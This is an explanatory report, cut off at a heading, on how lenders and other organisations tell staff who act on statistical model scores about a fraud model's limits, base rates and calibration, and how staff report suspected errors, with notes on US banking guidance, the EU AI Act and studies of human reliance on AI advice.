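# Telling staff who act on model scores about the model's limits, and how they report suspected errors

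## From a model's score to a person's decision

Banks, insurers, hospitals and public agencies use statistical models to sort large numbers of cases. The model gives each case a score, a number that expresses how likely some outcome is or how the case ranks against others. Sometimes a computer acts on the score alone, but often a staff member, such as a fraud analyst, credit underwriter or child-welfare screener, reads the score alongside the rest of the file and decides. A score user is a person who decides cases with the help of a score and did not build the model behind it.

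Every model has limits, meaning known conditions under which its scores are less accurate, mean something else, or should not be used. The people who built the model usually know some of these limits, but staff who act on its scores without knowing them may turn away an honest customer or let a fraud through. The builders also need to hear from these staff, who read individual files and are often the first to see evidence that a score is wrong. An organisation therefore has to decide what to tell staff about a model's limits, how they should report suspected errors, and who should take the cases they cannot settle.

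### One application, from data to decision

A hypothetical lender receives 100,000 loan applications a month. In 1,000 of them, the applicant has used a stolen identity or forged papers. The base rate of fraud, meaning its share of all cases before anyone sees a score, is therefore 1 in 100. The lender cannot afford to pay staff to read every file, so it uses a fraud model to pick out the ones worth reading.

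Developers built the model from past applications whose outcomes the lender had since learned. For each application, they had a row of data (stated income, age of the bank account, whether the address matched the credit bureau's record, how many other applications came from the same phone) and a label, fraud or honest. A fitting procedure then found the combination of inputs that best separated the fraudulent applications from the honest ones. When a new application arrives, software collects the same inputs and the model combines them into a score, which is a probability of fraud expressed as a number out of 100.

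The lender has also chosen a threshold, the score at or above which an application goes to an analyst. A lower threshold would catch more fraud and would also put more honest people in the queue. Applications below it skip the fraud review and go straight on to the credit decision. Each application at or above it becomes an alert. In a typical month the totals are these:

| | Fraudulent | Honest | Total |
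|---|---|---|---|
| Sent to an analyst | 800 | 1,980 | 2,780 |
| Not sent | 200 | 97,020 | 97,220 |
| Total | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

Ten analysts share the 2,780 alerts, about 13 each per working day. The model catches 80% of the 1,000 frauds and stops 2% of the 99,000 honest applicants, so most alerts are false alarms: 1,980, compared with 800 that are right. The share of alerts that are right, known as the positive predictive value, is 800 out of 2,780, or about 29%.

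One of those alerts concerns a man who wants a loan to buy a second-hand van. His score is 29 in 100, the average for all alerts. The analyst checks his identity document, asks for a bank statement and rings his employer, and finds nothing wrong. She releases the application, and he repays the loan in full.

The score was not an error, because it described a group of applications. Of every 100 with that score, about 29 are fraudulent and 71 are honest, and this man's was one of the 71. A fault in how the score was produced, such as a false input, could show that something had gone wrong, and so could a pattern across many cases. For example, if 1,000 applications scored 29 in 100 and only 60 proved fraudulent, instead of the expected 290 or so, the model would have poor calibration, meaning that its stated probabilities did not match the observed frequencies. One honest customer is not evidence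 of either problem. If the analysts reported every false alarm as a mistake, the lender would receive 1,980 reports a month, and a real fault would be very hard to find among them.

### Who can see what

Several groups of people stand behind the number on the analyst's screen, and each of them sees a different part of the process.

| Role | Work | What they see | What they seldom see |
|---|---|---|---|
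| Developers | Build the model | Past data, inputs, test results | Documents and phone calls in live cases |
| Validators | Check the model before use and at intervals | Design, tests, scores set against outcomes | How analysts use the score day to day |
| Model owner | Answers for performance, changes and documentation | Monthly totals, outcomes as they arrive, reports from staff | The evidence in a single file |
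| Analysts | Decide the alerts | One file at a time, with the customer's own answers | The model's overall record, and anything below the threshold |

If the lender bought its model, the list also includes a vendor, and the lender's own staff may never see the model's code or the data behind it.

Nobody sees the 200 missed frauds at the time of decision. They surface months later as unpaid loans, and the lender may record some of them as ordinary bad debt. Honest applicants whom an analyst turns down are even harder to find, because a loan the lender never made leaves no repayment record. Analysts can see the details of each file, which monthly totals don't show. But they may not use those details well, because people sometimes follow a system's output against the evidence in front of them, a tendency researchers call automation bias.

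### A limit, a suspected error and a hard case

Suppose that three more alerts reach the same analyst in one morning.

A nurse who moved to the country four months ago has a high score. Few past applications came from new arrivals, the credit bureau has no history for them, and the developers found in testing that the model scores them too high. Because this limit is already known, a report from the analyst would add nothing. She needs to know about the limit beforehand, from a limits notice (a short document or screen text in which the model owner explains the model's limits), so that she gives less weight to the score and more to the nurse's documents.

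The next applicant has banked with the lender for nine years, yet the screen shows an account age of zero days as the main reason for his score. Either the record is wrong or the link between the account system and the model has broken. This is a suspected error because she has reason to think the lender's systems produced the score wrongly, whether or not the man is honest. She decides his case on the other evidence. She does not have to prove the fault before reporting it to the model owner, who can check whether the same zero went into other applications.

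In the third file, the inputs are correct and no known limit of the model applies. The payslip looks genuine and the employer confirms the job, but the phone number also appears on an application that the lender found to be fraudulent last spring. The two applicants could be relatives sharing a phone or members of a fraud ring. This is a hard case because she can't tell which from the score and her own evidence, so she escalates it to a senior investigator, who has more time and wider powers to make enquiries.

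Sending a case down the wrong route can leave a fault in place or delay a decision. If she had only escalated the nine-year customer, the investigator would have cleared him, but the broken link would have kept distorting other people's scores. If she had reported the shared phone number as a model error, the applicant would have waited while the model owner looked for a fault and found none. Some files need two responses at once, because a false input can also leave a case unsettled. A suspected error can also become a known limit. If the model owner confirms the account-age fault but cannot repair it for a month, the analysts need to hear about it in the meantime.

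### What US banking agencies expect

The main official text on these matters in the United States is the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2. The Federal Reserve issued it on 17 April 2026 jointly with two other bank supervisors, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, to replace the 2011 guidance, SR 11-7. The agencies define a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into estimates. The invented lender's fraud model fits that definition, but a fixed rule that stops every application from a listed address does not.

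The agencies write, "Effective model use depends on a clear understanding of a model's limitations." They add that user feedback provides business insight for later development. Because material risk can remain even after rigorous validation, they say users benefit from understanding and communicating a model's limitations and from considering other information alongside its output. They also note that an accurate model can still carry high risk if people misapply it. When a bank must start using a model before validation is complete, they say sound practice includes telling the relevant stakeholders about its limitations.

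The agencies let each bank decide what analysts should read about a model and how they should give feedback. The guidance is not enforceable, and a bank will not face supervisory criticism merely for departing from it. The agencies can still act against violations of law and unsafe practices that stem from poor management of model risk. The law firm Orrick notes in *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) that the detailed discussion of override analysis has been removed. An override is a decision by a score user that departs from the score's recommendation. A bank that wants to learn from its analysts' overrides now has less official text to work from.

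The Federal Reserve and its partners expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, up from an earlier figure of $1 billion, according to Orrick. Smaller banks with heavy exposure to models may still find it relevant.

SR 26-2 does not cover generative AI, which produces text or images, or agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some independence. It still applies to other machine-learning models. If the lender added a language model that summarized each alert, SR 26-2 would cover the score on the analyst's screen but not the summary next to it, and the lender would have to rely on its general risk controls for the summary. In its own notice, *Model Risk Management* (2026), the OCC announced that it will request information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI, so more guidance may follow.

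### What the EU AI Act requires, and for which models

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 imposes binding duties, but most of the duties that concern score users apply only to systems the Act classes as high-risk. The Act divides these duties between the provider, who develops a system or has it developed and markets it or puts it into service under its own name, and the deployer, who uses it. A lender that builds a credit model for its own staff is both provider and deployer.

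Providers must supply instructions for use. The European Commission's *Article 13*, a page of its online edition of the Act, lists the contents. They include the system's purpose, its tested accuracy, the known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect that accuracy, and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups of people and the input data it needs. The instructions must also describe the human oversight measures under Article 14, including technical aids for interpreting the output. Much of a good limits notice could come from this list. But providers write the instructions for the deploying organisation, which still has to pass the information on to the analyst.

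The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the deployer's duties. Deployers must follow the system's instructions, monitor the system, and assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it. If they have reason to think that using the system as instructed may create a risk of the kind the Act covers, they must inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority without undue delay, and suspend use. They must report a serious incident immediately, first to the provider. Financial institutions fulfil the monitoring duty by complying with the internal-governance rules of EU financial services law.

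"Serious incident" has a narrow meaning. *EU AI Act Decoded* (2024), a guide by the law firm Steptoe, lists four kinds of harm: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. A credit model is most likely to cause the third kind, for instance through scores that unlawfully disadvantage an ethnic group. One mistyped income would seldom qualify, so most reports from analysts would never need to be sent outside the lender.

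When an incident qualifies, the provider must notify the authority. The European Commission's *Article 73* gives an outer limit of 15 days, shortened to 10 for a death and to two for a widespread infringement or a disruption of critical infrastructure. That period can start when the deployer becomes aware of the incident, so part of it may pass while an analyst's report sits unread in a shared mailbox. The provider must then investigate and correct the fault, but it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes until it has told the authorities.

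These four articles probably do not apply to the invented lender's fraud model. Annex III of the Act, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, classes systems that judge people's creditworthiness or give them a credit score as high-risk, but exempts AI used to detect financial fraud. For systems that do both, the law firm William Fry, in *High-Risk AI in Financial Services*, interprets the Commission's draft guidelines of 19 May 2026 as classifying them by intended purpose. On that reading, a credit-scoring system is high-risk whatever else it does, but a system whose main purpose is fraud detection is not. A lender that began using its fraud score to judge whether honest customers will repay would have to review the classification.

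The AI literacy duty in Article 4 of the Act covers both kinds of model. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the Act from 27 July 2026, rewrote that article. Providers and deployers of any AI system must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, considering each person's knowledge and the setting in which they use the system. They need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. This weak duty is the closest the Act comes to giving the ten fraud analysts a right to know about the model's limits.

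The same amendments postponed the high-risk rules, so Articles 13, 14 and 26 will apply to credit-scoring models from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. Sources differ on when Article 73, the reporting duty, starts to apply to these systems. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives 2 August 2026, whereas *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, from Latvia's central bank (Latvijas Banka), gives 2 December 2027. The later date makes better sense in practice, because the amendments also delayed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, and Article 73 cannot apply to credit models until those rules do.

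Models already in use may be exempt for longer. The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that a high-risk system in service before the relevant date comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A credit model that a private lender introduces in 2027 and leaves unchanged could therefore run for years without being subject to these duties. A full redesign in 2028 would trigger the duties, but it is less clear whether routine retraining on newer data would.

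## Choosing which limits to tell users about

A developer who has worked on the lender's fraud model for a year could probably name dozens of its weaknesses. Most would not help an analyst who has 13 alerts to decide in a day. The model owner needs the whole list to maintain the model, but has to pick out for analysts the few limits that would change what they do with a file.

### Drawing up the full list

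Validation reports are a good place to start, because they record where the model performs badly. They go out of date, so the owner should read them alongside monitoring reports, which compare scores with outcomes as the outcomes become known. The Federal Reserve's guidance suggests that a monitoring plan may include regularly reassessing the limits that developers found at the start.

A data dictionary lists the model's inputs, where each one comes from and how the system records a missing value. It can reveal limits that performance tests miss. In the lender's system, for instance, an account age of zero might mean a new account or a failed lookup. Records of past faults can also reveal such limits, since a link that has broken once may break again.

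If the lender bought the model, the owner has to rely more on the vendor's documents. The Federal Reserve and its partners consider it sound practice for a bank to understand a bought model's design, development data and performance. Any question the vendor will not answer also belongs on the list.

The owner should also ask the analysts which kinds of cases they already treat differently, and why. Analysts see only the alerts and remember striking cases best, so the developers should check each suggestion against the data. For every limit, the owner should record when it applies, what the evidence is, and whether the scores tend to be too high or too low. An analyst who hears only that the model is "less accurate for new arrivals" can't tell whether to distrust high scores or low scores for that group.

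### Six kinds of limit

Sometimes a model predicts a stand-in for what its users care about. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a well-known example from the mid-1990s. A project built models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. One model, made of readable rules, learned that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying than other patients.

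Asthmatic patients with pneumonia did die less often than other pneumonia patients in the data, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care and the care was effective. Doctors deciding whom to admit needed to know how dangerous the illness would be without that care, but the data recorded deaths among patients who had received it. A hospital that followed the model could have sent asthmatic patients home because intensive care had saved earlier ones. When Caruana and colleagues fitted a newer kind of model to records of 14,199 patients, asthma again appeared to lower the risk of death, as did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. They suspected that effective care explained the last two as well.

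The lender's model has a milder version of this problem. Its developers wanted to predict fraud, but their labels covered only the fraud that the lender had recognised. If the lender recorded some stolen-identity loans as ordinary bad debt, the model learned to treat those applications as honest.

A model can also be sound for one purpose and unsafe for another. In slides from a talk, Caruana (2022) calls the pneumonia model a good one for health insurers but says that it needs repair before anyone uses it for treatment decisions. An insurer wants to know what happens to asthmatic patients under normal care, and the model predicts that correctly. *Presenting machine learning model information to clinical end users* (Sendak, Gao and colleagues, 2020) describes a hospital team that had built a model to predict the risk of death during a hospital stay, which was meant to prompt early conversations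 about goals of care. Someone then asked whether it could also be used to decide who went to intensive care. The team didn't see the danger until they thought of the asthma case. The equivalent mistake at the lender would be to use the fraud score to set an honest customer's credit limit.

Inputs may be missing, late or wrong. In the pneumonia data, 91% of patients had a recorded heart rate of zero, which meant that staff had not measured the rate or had assumed it was normal. Zero meant the same for a blood test of kidney function, and the model treated an unmeasured result as a sign of lower risk, presumably because doctors seldom ordered the test for patients who looked healthy. That pattern holds only while doctors keep the same testing habits. At the lender, the address check compares an application with the credit bureau's record, which may not show a house move for several weeks.

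Some groups get less accurate scores than others, and an overall accuracy figure doesn't show this. *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (2023) includes a summary card for a system that looks for traffic lights in blurred photographs. The system's average accuracy was 78%, but its accuracy on images with one to four traffic lights was only 62%. The main group that the lender's model scores less accurately is people who, like the nurse, have recently moved to the country.

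Conditions change after developers build a model. Suppose the lender began offering loans through car dealers, and one dealer sent in 40 applications a month from the same phone. In the older data, many applications from one phone pointed to a fraud ring. The model would still treat the dealer's applications as a sign of fraud, even though the dealer was submitting them for its customers.

Some relevant facts never reach the model. The lender's software calculates the fraud score before anyone opens a payslip or rings an employer, so whatever the analyst learns from those checks is new evidence. But the score already reflects account age, so an analyst who lowers her risk estimate because the account is old counts the same fact twice.

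### Scores from language models

Some organisations now get scores from large language models, which generate text and can rate a document when instructed. Suppose the lender had one read each applicant's payslips and letters and rate their consistency from 0 to 100. All six kinds of limit could affect that rating, and it would have other limits of its own. Most of the research concerns models that grade essays or judge other systems' answers, so the lender would have to run similar tests on its own files to learn how large the problems were.

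Unlike an ordinary fraud model, a language model may return different scores for the same inputs, partly because it normally chooses its words with some randomness. Developers can reduce the randomness by lowering a setting called temperature, but some variation remains even at zero. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), one small model's verdicts flipped between repeated trials 13.9% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 7.9% at zero. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) covers four stronger models, each with a fixed version and a temperature of zero. The rate of varying verdicts ranged from 0.13% for the steadiest model to between 5% and 10% for the least steady, and reached about 40% on close calls. In the lender's case, the close calls would be applications near the threshold, where a second run could change whether an analyst sees the file.

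A model owner who watched only monthly averages would miss this variation in individual scores. In *ListQA* (2026), a language model scored three sets of 9,045 answers five times each. The average scores moved by at most 0.0017 on a scale from 0 to 1, but between 10% and 14% of the individual answers did not get the same score every time.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured how far accuracy falls when a model has to be right consistently. It tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right on every repeated run and close variant of a question. The gap is probably wider than it would be on ordinary questions, because the researchers built the test from questions that at least one model had already got wrong. Even so, a validation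 report that gives accuracy on a single run could make a language model look more dependable than it is.

Averaging several runs of a model makes its score steadier, but not necessarily more accurate. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), 12 language models graded the same essays. The harshest and the most lenient differed by an average of 219 points on a 1,000-point scale, although their rankings of the essays matched human rankings about equally well. Averaging repeated scores left each model's bias in place. All five version changes also shifted the grades, by up to 133 points, so a threshold that suited one version might not suit the next. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026), a model that marked 60 physics essays reproduced its own ranking far better than it matched the human markers' ranking.

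The wording of the instructions can also affect a model's scores. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026) reports that replacing a structured set of scoring criteria with a single sentence reduced one model's agreement with the correct verdicts by 4.8 to 6.5 percentage points, whereas changing the temperature moved it by 0.6 points at most. The lender should therefore treat a change to the instructions as a change to the model and retest it, and analysts should not write their own instructions.

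Language models can also give confidence figures, but these can be badly wrong. In *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a set of very hard academic questions, every model tested had a calibration error above 70%. Those models are now old, but *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?* (2026) found a related problem in newer ones. Researchers showed models examples of one kind of visual question and asked how many of 100 similar questions they would get right. The average prediction was about 84, whether or not a model could answer the examples. An analyst can learn little from a figure such as "95% confident" until the model owner has compared such figures with outcomes.

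A language model can also give fluent reasons for its score, but it generates them as text, just as it generates the score, and they may not describe what produced the number. If the model's reasons include a wrong tax code on a payslip, the analyst can check the code, but she should not treat a well-written explanation as evidence that the score is right. Marks for separate qualities need similar care. Sunkavalli found that when a model gave several marks in one reply, they partly reflected a single overall impression, and that asking for each mark separately halved this effect.

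The model owner can deal with many of these problems without involving the analysts. Sunkavalli recommends keeping the model version fixed and regularly re-scoring a set of documents that people have already graded. A set of 20 essays was enough to detect four of the five version shifts. In the worst case, comparing a model's grades with human ones and correcting the difference cut the share of essays that the model wrongly failed from 56% to 10%. Models disagreed with human graders over particular essays even after this correction, so an analyst would still need to know that a difference of a few points between two applicants means very little.

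### What happens when people learn about weak spots

*Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023) tested whether people make better decisions when they know the kinds of cases an AI system tends to get wrong. The study assigned each of 225 online workers to one of three tasks: spotting fake hotel reviews, labelling satellite images or identifying birds. Within each task, 25 people worked alone, 25 saw the AI's answers, and 25 saw the answers with a warning about the kinds of items the AI handled badly.

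The AI was a mock-up, so the researchers could set its accuracy. Each person judged 30 items. The AI was right on 95% of the 20 items in the main group, 40% of the five in one weak group and 20% of the five in another. In the review task, the weak groups were reviews of fewer than 50 words and reviews with more than three exclamation marks. In the bird task, they were two pairs of similar species. A typical warning gave the AI's accuracy for that type of item as 20%. The researchers had told everyone who used the AI that it was 90% accurate overall, but it was right on 73% of these 30 items.

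In two of the three tasks, people who had the AI and the warnings were more accurate than people working alone, by about 14 percentage points on reviews and 8 on birds. In the satellite task, people were already about 90% accurate without help, and neither version of the AI made a significant difference overall. Adding warnings to the AI did not significantly change accuracy overall in any task, which is the important result for anyone planning a limits notice. With about 25 people in each group, though, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit.

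The results for the weak groups suggest that a warning can help when people have another good way to judge the case. People who saw the AI's wrong answers about two similar woodpeckers, with no warning, did worse than people who had no AI. Those who saw the warning avoided this loss, because they could look at the bird again and tell which it was. On the fake reviews, the warnings made no significant difference to either weak group. A review was either genuine or fake, so someone who knew the AI was right 20% of the time could have reversed its answers and been right 80% of the time. Few people seem to have done this. They knew the AI was probably wrong, but they had no other good way to judge the review, and the warning did not tell them what to do.

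Part of the gain came from the main group of reviews, which carried no warnings. On these, people with the AI alone were about 13 points more accurate than unaided people, and those who also saw warnings on other reviews were about 20 points more accurate. Cabrera and colleagues suggest that people rely more on an AI in general once they can see where it fails. This is plausible, but the difference between the two AI groups was not statistically significant here either, and people who saw the warnings did not rate the AI as more trustworthy or helpful.

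Greater reliance helped in this experiment because the AI was right on 95% of the items without warnings. In the lender's queue, only 29% of alerts are right. If a notice about new arrivals led analysts to treat every other alert as probable fraud, it would hurt honest customers. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) raises the same concern. When AI advice was more detailed, people decided appropriately whether to follow it 66.9% of the time, up from 61.8%. They were no better at telling good advice from bad, but they had become more willing to follow it, and this helped because the AI was right in 75% of cases.

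Cabrera's experiment doesn't seem to have been replicated exactly. The closest later study, *Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025), asked 272 people to judge whether someone earned more than $80,000 a year. People who saw the AI's answer together with its accuracy for similar individuals were right 81.5% of the time, significantly more than people working alone (78%). Those who saw only the answer were right 79% of the time. But the researchers had deliberately given half of the AI's mistakes misleadingly high accuracy figures. People who saw those figures were more likely to follow the AI than people who saw only its answer, though they were less likely to follow it when the figures were rightly low.

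The traffic-light study, *Effective Human-AI Teams*, used examples and feedback to teach people about an AI's weak areas before they started work. Their accuracy was 82.6%, compared with 77.2% for people who had the AI but not the lessons. The same method made no difference when people answered exam questions with a language model's help. On-screen advice about when to use the AI did not significantly improve results in either task, with or without the lessons.

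These findings may not fully apply to fraud analysts. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of studies in this field, reports that many rely on online workers and about a third use simulated AI. Analysts know their work far better than online workers know the tasks they are given, and they can phone an employer or ask for another document. Warnings may therefore help analysts more than they helped people judging hotel reviews, but nobody has shown this.

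### Cutting the list

Cabrera and colleagues designed their warnings to pass three tests, which a model owner can also use to shorten a list of limits:

- **Actionable:** the information helps the user decide whether to depart from the model's answer, and what to do instead.
- **Simple:** it is short and easy to interpret and remember. Earlier research had found that people work better with an AI whose errors are easy to define, and that too much detail about a model makes its errors harder to spot.
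- **Significant:** the problem is common or has serious consequences. People start to ignore warnings that appear all the time.

The tests came from earlier studies, and the experiment did not compare warnings that passed them with warnings that failed. The tests also assume that the limit is real. The misleading figures in Behzad's study show that warning users about a false limit can do harm, so the owner should check the evidence for a limit before telling users about it.

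Suppose that the owner of the lender's model has confirmed ten limits:

| Limit | Where the owner found it | Tell the analysts? |
|---|---|---|
| The model scores people new to the country too high | Validation report | Yes |
| The address check lags behind a recent move | Analysts, then the data dictionary | Yes |
| The score leaves out documents and phone calls | Data dictionary | Yes |
| The score does not measure ability to repay | Developers' statement of purpose | Yes |
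| The fraud labels leave out some fraud recorded as bad debt | Developers' notes | No, not actionable |
| The model misses 200 frauds a month | Monitoring report | No, not actionable |
| The supplier of phone data will not explain how it matches numbers | Vendor's papers | No, not actionable |
| Scores run low for self-employed people with a joint account under two years old at another bank | Validation report | No, not simple |
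| Scores run one point high in December | Monitoring report | No, not significant |
| The software once read monthly incomes as annual ones | Fault log | No, repaired |

The limit on new arrivals is worth telling analysts about because they can give more weight to identity papers and a call to the employer, and because a mistake could deny an honest person a loan. The limit on recent movers is worth including because they appear in the queue every day and a tenancy agreement usually explains the mismatch. For every alert, analysts need to know that what they find in documents and calls is new evidence, and that strong evidence should move them away from the score. The warning about ability to repay fits in one sentence and prevents a misuse that could harm many honest customers.

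The missed frauds are a serious problem, but fraud analysts cannot act on them because those applications never reach their queue. Credit underwriters do see those applications, so the owner needs a separate list for them, which should say that an application without an alert may still be fraudulent. The limit on self-employed applicants is too complicated to remember, but software could recognise the combination and show a short message on only those files. The owner keeps all ten limits in the model's documentation for developers and validators.

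Four limits happened to pass in this example. Cabrera and colleagues warned people about only two weak groups in each task, so their experiment doesn't show how many limits an analyst can keep in mind.

### Fixing the model instead

If the lender knows that its model scores new arrivals too high, correcting the model is sometimes better than asking ten analysts to work around the error. The pneumonia researchers could have removed the asthma error from their simpler models by changing a single weight or deleting a rule. They could also have repaired their neural networks, which were their most accurate models, but nobody could read the networks well enough to find out what else they had learned. For example, the networks might have rated pregnant women as low-risk for the same reason they rated asthmatic patients that way. The team chose a simpler model that it could inspect and accepted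 some loss of accuracy.

Other faults are harder to repair. Cabrera and colleagues cite interviews in which developers described fixing one problem and causing another elsewhere in the model, and research on teams that avoided updates for fear of breaking something. A repair may also need new data, which can be expensive and slow to collect. Cabrera and colleagues present warnings as a way to help people work with an imperfect model while its developers try to improve it.

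The objection is partly right about the lender's own list. A faster feed from the credit bureau would largely solve the problem with recent movers, and the lender could prevent misuse of the fraud score by removing it from the screen where underwriters set credit limits. It should do both if the cost is reasonable. Correcting the scores of new arrivals will take longer, because the developers need more applications from them and then have to wait months to learn which were fraudulent. No repair to the current model will let it use what the analyst learns from a later phone call.

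The owner also has to revise the list whenever the model changes. Once the faster feed is working, an address mismatch will be a more reliable sign of fraud, but analysts who remember the old warning may still dismiss a mismatch.

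## Saying in numbers how far a score can be trusted

Some limits are of little use to an analyst without a figure. If she reads that the model scores new arrivals too high, she knows to discount their scores but not by how much. Developers have many figures about a model's accuracy, but most don't help her judge a single case. When she reviews an alert, she needs to know how often alerts like it turn out to be fraud.

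### Figures from one month of applications

The model owner can work out five figures from the lender's monthly totals.

| Figure | Calculation | Lender | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | Frauds ÷ all applications | 1,000 ÷ 100,000 = 1% | How common fraud is before anyone sees a score |
| Sensitivity | Frauds flagged ÷ all frauds | 800 ÷ 1,000 = 80% | How much of the fraud the model catches |
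| False alarm rate | Honest applicants flagged ÷ all honest applicants | 1,980 ÷ 99,000 = 2% | How many honest people the model stops |
| Positive predictive value | Frauds flagged ÷ all alerts | 800 ÷ 2,780 = 29% | How often an alert is right |
| Fraud among cases not flagged | Frauds missed ÷ all cases not flagged | 200 ÷ 97,220 = 0.2% | How often a case without an alert is fraudulent |

Fraud analysts can act on the positive predictive value. Credit underwriters see the applications that the model let through, so they can act on the fraud rate among those, about 2 in every 1,000. Sensitivity and the false alarm rate are mainly useful to the owner, who has to choose the threshold.

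Only 29% of the model's alerts are right, even though it catches 80% of fraud and wrongly flags only 2% of honest applicants. Honest applicants outnumber fraudulent ones by 99 to 1, so 2% of the honest group is more people than 80% of the fraudulent group. An analyst who hears only the 80% and 2% figures might conclude that an alert is at least 80% likely to be right. The term "false alarm rate" is also ambiguous, because it could mean the 2% of honest applicants who are flagged or the 71% of alerts that are false. The owner should always state what each percentage is a percentage of.

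The positive predictive value (PPV) can also be calculated from the three rates at the top of the table:

PPV = (base rate × sensitivity) ÷ [(base rate × sensitivity) + ((1 − base rate) × false alarm rate)]

For the lender, this is 0.008 ÷ (0.008 + 0.0198), which is again 29%. The formula is useful when the base rate changes. If fraud halved to 500 cases a month and the other two rates stayed the same, the unchanged model would flag 400 frauds and 1,990 honest applicants, and only 17% of alerts would be right.

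Hospitals see the same effect. *Diagnostic performance and clinical applications of artificial intelligence for intracranial bleeding detection*, a meta-analysis of AI that detects bleeding in brain scans, estimates that 40% to 50% of alerts are false in emergency departments where few patients have a bleed. Alerts are more reliable among high-risk patients, more than a third of whom have a bleed. A lender that buys a model should therefore calculate the PPV from its own applications instead of copying the vendor's figure.

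### One overall figure for two different groups

The 29% is an average, and it is inaccurate for some customers. Suppose the owner separates applicants with less than six months of credit history, such as the nurse, from everyone else.

| | Under six months of history | Longer history | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications | 10,000 | 90,000 | 100,000 |
| Frauds | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |
| Alerts | 545 | 2,235 | 2,780 |
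| Alerts that are right | 50 (9%) | 750 (34%) | 800 (29%) |
| Frauds missed | 50 (50%) | 150 (17%) | 200 (20%) |
| Frauds per 1,000 cases not flagged | 5.3 | 1.7 | 2.1 |

Fraud is equally common among applicants with short histories and those with longer ones, at 1 in 100. But the model has little data on people with short histories, so it is worse at telling honest applicants from fraudulent ones in that group. It wrongly flags 5% of honest applicants with short histories, compared with 1.7% of honest applicants with longer histories.

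An analyst who knew only the overall figure would think the nurse's alert was three times as likely to be right as it is, and would slightly underrate alerts on customers with longer histories. An underwriter would underestimate the risk of fraud among new customers without alerts, assuming it was 2 in 1,000 when it is about 5 in 1,000 for someone with a short history. For these customers, both an alert and the absence of one are weaker evidence than the overall figures suggest.

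### Why a score of 80 need not mean 80%

Some scores look like probabilities but aren't. A score of 80 might be a rank, meaning that the application scored higher than 80% of the others. Only 1 in 100 applications at this lender is fraudulent, so an application with that rank would almost certainly be legitimate.

A percentage can also measure something other than a probability. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, studied software that checks whether two photographs show the same person. The software calculates a distance between the faces from 0 to 1, which the researchers displayed as a similarity percentage, so a distance of 0.75 became 25%. It labels the faces a mismatch when the distance is above 0.40, which means a similarity below 60%. It would therefore label a pair with 55% similarity as two different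 people, although a user could easily read the figure as a 55% chance of a match.

Even a score that developers intended as a probability may be poorly calibrated, so that it does not match how often the predicted outcome occurs. Li and Steyvers (2026) note in *Learning to Trust* that neural networks and large language models are particularly prone to overconfidence, meaning they are right less often than their stated confidence implies.

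To check calibration, the owner sorts past cases into a few bands by score and compares the average score in each band with the share that proved fraudulent. The lender's 2,780 alerts might look like this:

| Score | Alerts | Average score | Frauds expected | Frauds found | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 20 | 1,400 | 12 | 168 | 190 | 14% |
| 20 to 39 | 700 | 28 | 196 | 205 | 29% |
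| 40 to 59 | 380 | 50 | 190 | 195 | 51% |
| 60 and over | 300 | 82 | 246 | 210 | 70% |
| All alerts | 2,780 | 29 | 800 | 800 | 29% |

The totals match exactly, and the three lower bands are close enough that chance could explain the differences. But in the top band, the average score was 82 and only 70% of the applications were fraudulent. Developers can correct this by adjusting the scores to fit the observed frequencies. Until they do, the owner can tell analysts that about 70 in 100 alerts with a score of 60 or more involve fraud.

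The owner should repeat the check for any group that the model may treat differently. Suppose the 545 alerts on people with short histories also had an average score of 29. The scores would imply about 158 frauds among them, but there were only 50. The table for all alerts would not show this error because scores for other customers were slightly too low, which would offset it.

### Why the AUC does not help with a single alert

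Developers often summarise a model's accuracy with the area under the curve, or AUC. This is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen fraudulent application a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

The AUC is useful for comparing two models on the same data, but an analyst has to decide what to do with a single application. Sendak and colleagues point out that the AUC doesn't reflect how common the outcome is or how well the model is calibrated, and conclude that it gives a clinician no guidance on how to act on an alert. In the lender's case, if fraud halved, the share of alerts that were right would fall from 29% to 17%, yet the AUC could stay the same. It would also stay the same if a software fault halved every score, because the applications would keep their order.

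Clinicians have made similar complaints. *Understanding Clinicians' Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Mingels, 2026) reports interviews with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. The clinicians found the AUC hard to use without more context, and some asked for sensitivity and specificity (the share of people without the condition whom the model does not flag) at their decision threshold. This was a small group of volunteers from specialist hospitals, but the finding may still apply to fraud analysts, who also work with one threshold at a time.

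### Counts instead of percentages

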